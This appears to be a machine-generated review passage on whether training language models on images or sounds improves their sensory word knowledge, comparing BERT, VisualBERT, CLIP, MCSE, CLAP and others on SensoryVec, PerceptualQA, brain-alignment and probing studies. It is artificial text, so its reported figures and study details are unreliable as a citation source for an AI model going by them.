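With so few triples, chance can affect the scores considerably. The standard error of a proportion p over n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.4 points for BERT's overall score. The standard error of the difference between BERT and VisualBERT is about 3.5 points if their errors are independent, so the 8-point drop is probably real. The other four pairs differ by at most three triples. CLIP's lead over BERT on visual words is 10 triples, or 4.9 points with a standard error of 4.4, and could easily be due to chance.

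CLIP scores 4.9 points higher than BERT on visual words and 9.6 points lower on the others. The gap between these differences is about 2.1 standard errors, as one would expect if learning from pictures improved knowledge of how things look but worsened knowledge of other words. All five pairs in the table show a difference in the same direction, though in three of them it amounts to about one triple.

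SensoryVec is a doubtful measure of sensory knowledge. It covers values, such as hot or cold, which strength ratings leave out. But a model can pass by knowing only which words are synonyms, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the senses. Yang and colleagues give examples of errors due to word form and rarity. Models put "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", and "black" closer to "white" than to "sable". A person with perfect eyesight who didn't know the word "sable" would also have trouble with the second example.

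Antonyms are also close together in text-based vectors whether or not they are sensory, since "legal" and "illegal" fit the same sentences just as "wet" and "dry" do. Running the same test on non-sensory adjectives would show whether sensory contrasts are especially hard. The method also relies on raw cosines, which a shared component can distort, and on the last layer. That choice more plausibly explains GPT-2's score of 50.43 percent than an inability to distinguish "wet" from "dry" does.

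### Answering questions about the senses

Yang and colleagues' second test, PerceptualQA, has 1,400 four-option multiple-choice questions, 1,000 of them about vision. Examples include which fruit has the roughest skin and whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. People answered 86 percent of the questions correctly, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69 percent correctly.

In the four matched pairs, the vision-language model beat its text-only counterpart by 3.4, 2.7, 1.6 and 1.6 points, an average of 2.32. Yang and colleagues see no clear advantage in this. If only one model in a pair is right on 30 percent of the 1,400 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.30/1400), or about 1.5 points. On that assumption, only the largest gain exceeds two standard errors. But all four gains are positive, and their average is 3.2 standard errors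 if the errors in the four comparisons are independent and 1.6 if they are identical. The true figure must be between these two, because all the pairs answered the same questions. A small real gain therefore seems more likely than none.

The improvement may not have come from training on images. The average gain was larger on visual questions (2.7 points) than on the rest (1.4), as expected if images helped. But the pair with the largest gain, Vicuna and LLaVA, improved more on non-visual questions (5.3 points) than on visual ones (2.7). Vicuna scored only 38 percent to begin with, and LLaVA may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions during its extra training.

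The visual questions also test a mix of abilities. On questions about the attributes of colours, such as whether burgundy is more purplish than red, the text-only model Qwen-Max scored 85 percent and people scored 66. Colour, the classic weakness of models in 2021, was therefore not a weakness here. The hardest questions were about numbers and letters that had been rotated or cut, such as which way the lower half of a 3 opens. People scored 93 percent on these, and the best model scored 45. This gap mostly reflects poor spatial reasoning, and it is a poor guide to what current models can do because the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

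Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on text alone, using 1,120 of the questions, raised its accuracy on the remaining 280 from 58 to 79 percent. That gain was nine times the average gain from image training. The test questions followed the same templates as the training questions, which must have helped. The accuracy of three Qwen2 models, which the researchers fine-tuned with a lighter method, hardly changed.

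### Experiential ratings and brain responses

In *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, Bavaresco and Fernández (2025) make the comparison closest to the sensorimotor norms. They used RSA to compare the models' vectors for 320 nouns with ratings of those nouns on 48 of Binder's features. They also compared the vectors with brain activity that other researchers had recorded while 36 people read the nouns in a scanner.

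The main comparison is between SimCSE and MCSE. Both start from BERT and learn from a million Wikipedia sentences to produce better sentence vectors, and MCSE also learns to match 83,000 photographs with their captions. CLAP, a third model that builds on BERT, learns to match 633,526 sound clips with descriptions of them.

| Model | Extra training | Correlation with experiential ratings |
|---|---|---|
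| BERT | None | 0.53 |
| SimCSE | Text | 0.52 |
| MCSE | Text, and images with captions | 0.45 |
| CLAP | Sounds with descriptions | 0.03 |

The text-only models also matched the brain data better. After the researchers removed what MCSE shared with SimCSE, MCSE's correlation with brain activity fell to zero, so the images seem to have added nothing detectable in the brain data.

CLAP is the clearest case of training that damages word knowledge. Its text encoder began as BERT, with a correlation of 0.53, and ended at 0.03. This drop is weak evidence against learning meaning from sound, because CLAP, unlike MCSE, had no task on ordinary text to preserve what BERT had learned, and descriptions of sound clips cover a small part of the vocabulary. The correlation also measures only distances, so a probe might still recover some of the ratings.

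The comparison includes no version of MCSE trained on the captions without the photographs, so the captions could have caused the drop from 0.52 to 0.45. Bavaresco and Fernández suspect that captions shift vectors towards concrete meanings. Half of their nouns name events, such as social gatherings, which photographs show less directly than tools or animals. When they repeated the brain comparison with only object nouns, BERT and VisualBERT no longer differed significantly, although SimCSE stayed ahead of MCSE. The 48 features also include some that a model could not learn from pictures, such as time, and a correlation over whole profiles includes these as well as the visual features.

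### The opposite result with words in context

A year later, Bavaresco, Fernández and two co-authors found the opposite, using brain recordings of 16 people who saw 180 words, each in six sentences or with six pictures. When the words appeared in sentences, VisualBERT correlated most strongly with activity in the brain's language network (0.10). It significantly outperformed BERT, which had done better in the earlier study. LXMERT, another vision-language model, also outperformed BERT. The newer LLaVA and IDEFICS2 did no better in that network than the text-only models they build on.

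Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that the earlier study didn't detect people's sensory knowledge because isolated nouns didn't engage it enough. That is plausible, but the studies also used different words, people and brain regions. The context given to the model can't be the whole explanation, because VisualBERT's best match came from the first layer, where vectors contain little information from the rest of the sentence. The differences are also less certain than the tests imply, because differences this small could be significant only if the tests treated all 16,110 word pairs as independent.

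With pictures, the vision-language models outperformed the text-only models by a wider margin, and VisualBERT reached 0.48 in the visual network, but these models also received the picture that the person in the scanner was looking at. Without the pictures, the correlations of CLIP, VisualBERT and LLaVA dropped sharply, while those of LXMERT and IDEFICS2 hardly changed. LXMERT and VisualBERT still stayed ahead of BERT, and IDEFICS2 ahead of Mistral, but LLaVA fell behind its text-only counterpart in the visual network. So some of these models seem to have learned something relevant during training, from the images or from the captions. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) found significant matches for all 15 of its text-only and multimodal models, so a match with the brain doesn't require images.

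### What a model learns from images alone

The gains may be small because images and text teach much of the same thing. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, trained linear probes to predict 278 properties of 1,854 objects, such as "is green" or "tastes sweet". The inputs were word vectors from language models, or vectors that image models computed from photographs of the objects. Some of the image models had never trained on a single word. The scores are F1 minus what guessing would achieve:

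| Model | Trained on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 50.1 |
| Gemma | Text | 49.8 |
| Swin-V2 | Images | 47.0 |
| DeBERTa v3 | Text | 45.5 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 44.5 |
| GloVe | Text | 39.1 |
| SigLIP, untrained | Nothing | 15.4 |

Taste was among the easiest kinds of property to predict, even though image models receive no taste input. Oneata and colleagues point out that everything that tastes sweet or good in their data is a food, and foods are easy to recognize in photographs. Across properties, the models did better the more closely a property coincided with a single category, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.59 for most models. If a probe mostly detects categories, and text already supplies them, adding images will barely change its score.

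The models in this study differ in size, data and objective, so their ranking doesn't show what images add. GPT-4o also filled in the objects' properties, which increased the number labelled as tasting good from 28 to 335, and its judgements may favour models trained on similar data. The ranking changed on Binder's human ratings for the 155 words that the two datasets share. The two text-only models, Gemma and DeBERTa, had the smallest errors, 0.67 and 0.68 on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.71 for SigLIP.

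### Asking a text-only model to imagine seeing

A text-only model's vectors can also move closer to those of an image model without any new training. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* tests this with Qwen3 models, which its authors describe as trained only on text. The researchers gave a model the caption of a picture, asked it to imagine seeing or hearing the scene, and let it write 128 tokens. They averaged its vectors over that text and compared them with the vectors that DINOv2 computed from the pictures themselves. For a set of n items, the measure is

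alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖ(i) ∩ N′ₖ(i)| / k

where Nₖ(i) and N′ₖ(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two models. With 1,024 captions and k = 10, unrelated models would share about 1 percent of neighbours.

Asking the largest model to "see" brought its vectors closer to those of DINOv2, a model trained on images, and further from those of BEATs, a model trained on sounds. Asking it to "hear" had the opposite effect. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the "see" cue, the model wrote about fried rice and an omelette, and the neighbours were pictures of food. Adding ten random visual words to a caption lowered the alignment, so sensory vocabulary alone doesn't produce the effect.

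These effects appeared only after the model had written the description. In the vectors for the prompt itself, the cues slightly reduced the alignment. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* is therefore evidence that a text-only model can retrieve visual information and put it into words. It is not evidence that the information was already prominent in the model's vectors for the caption. This distinction matters for matched comparisons because nearly all of them use vectors from a single pass. The cue also raised a model's accuracy from 64.8 to 67.1 percent on questions about pictures described to it only in captions. Image training added about as much on PerceptualQA, but the two tests are too different for the similarity to mean much.

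### Adding the norms to the training

*Enriching Language Models with Visually-grounded Word Vectors and the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Kennington, 2021) describes an older experiment that tried to supply the missing experience directly. Kennington replaced the input vectors of ELECTRA, a small relative of BERT, with vectors from two sources. One was each word's entry in the Lancaster norms, 39 numbers that include averages, standard deviations and summary measures. The other was a set of 100 Google images per word. For "red", for example, Kennington trained a classifier to tell pictures of red things from other pictures and used its weights as the word's vector.

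| Input vectors | Paraphrase accuracy | Grammaticality correlation | Ambiguity accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA's own | 0.730 | 0.449 | 0.563 |
| Norms | 0.708 | 0.390 | 0.535 |
| Images, kept fixed | 0.760 | 0.000 | 0.563 |
| Norms and images, kept fixed | 0.792 | 0.459 | 0.563 |

Kennington takes the last row as evidence that sensorimotor knowledge helps. The result is mixed, because the norms alone lowered every score and the images alone eliminated the model's ability to judge grammar. The version with only the norms also had 39 numbers per word instead of 128. Spotting paraphrases or bad grammar takes little knowledge of how things taste or feel, so the experiment tests whether such knowledge is useful for language in general, not whether text-only models already have it.

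### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The next table lists what the main comparisons kept the same.

| Comparison | Same starting weights | Same text | Outcome for the model with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues' twins | Yes | Yes | Mostly small gains |
| Yang and colleagues, BERT and VisualBERT | Yes | No | 8.0 points lower |
| Yang and colleagues, question pairs | Yes | No | 2.3 points higher on average |
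| Bavaresco and Fernández, SimCSE and MCSE | Yes | No | 0.52 falls to 0.45 |
| Paik and colleagues, RoBERTa and CLIP | No | No | 0.55 rises to 0.64 |

Only the comparisons between twins isolate the effect of the images, and that effect was slight. The larger changes, whether gains or losses, all come from comparisons in which the text also differed. For example, VisualBERT scored worse than BERT on SensoryVec, but this may well be due to the captions. In Yun and colleagues' study, the captions alone lowered VisualBERT's scores on several tests, and adding the images recovered some of the loss.

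The result also depends on which words a study tests. Images helped most with colours and concrete nouns and least with events and non-visual adjectives, so a study that averages over all of these will find a gain or a loss depending on the mix. The measure matters too. Paik and colleagues trained a network on the vectors, while SensoryVec and RSA compare distances. A model could gain information about colour and still score worse on a distance-based measure if training on captions disturbed the rest of its vectors.

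Almost all of this evidence concerns vision. CLAP is the only model in these comparisons that learned words from sound, and none learned from touch or bodily movement. Yang and colleagues do mention recent work that adds touch data to language models. According to grounded theories, text should be weakest on touch and movement, and a photograph of a lemon gives a model little information about how it feels to squeeze one.

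None of these studies fitted a separate probe for each sense to both models in a matched pair. Without that comparison, losses on some senses can hide gains on others. For example, CLIP's overall score on SensoryVec was only 1.1 points below BERT's because its lead on visual words partly offset a larger deficit on the rest.
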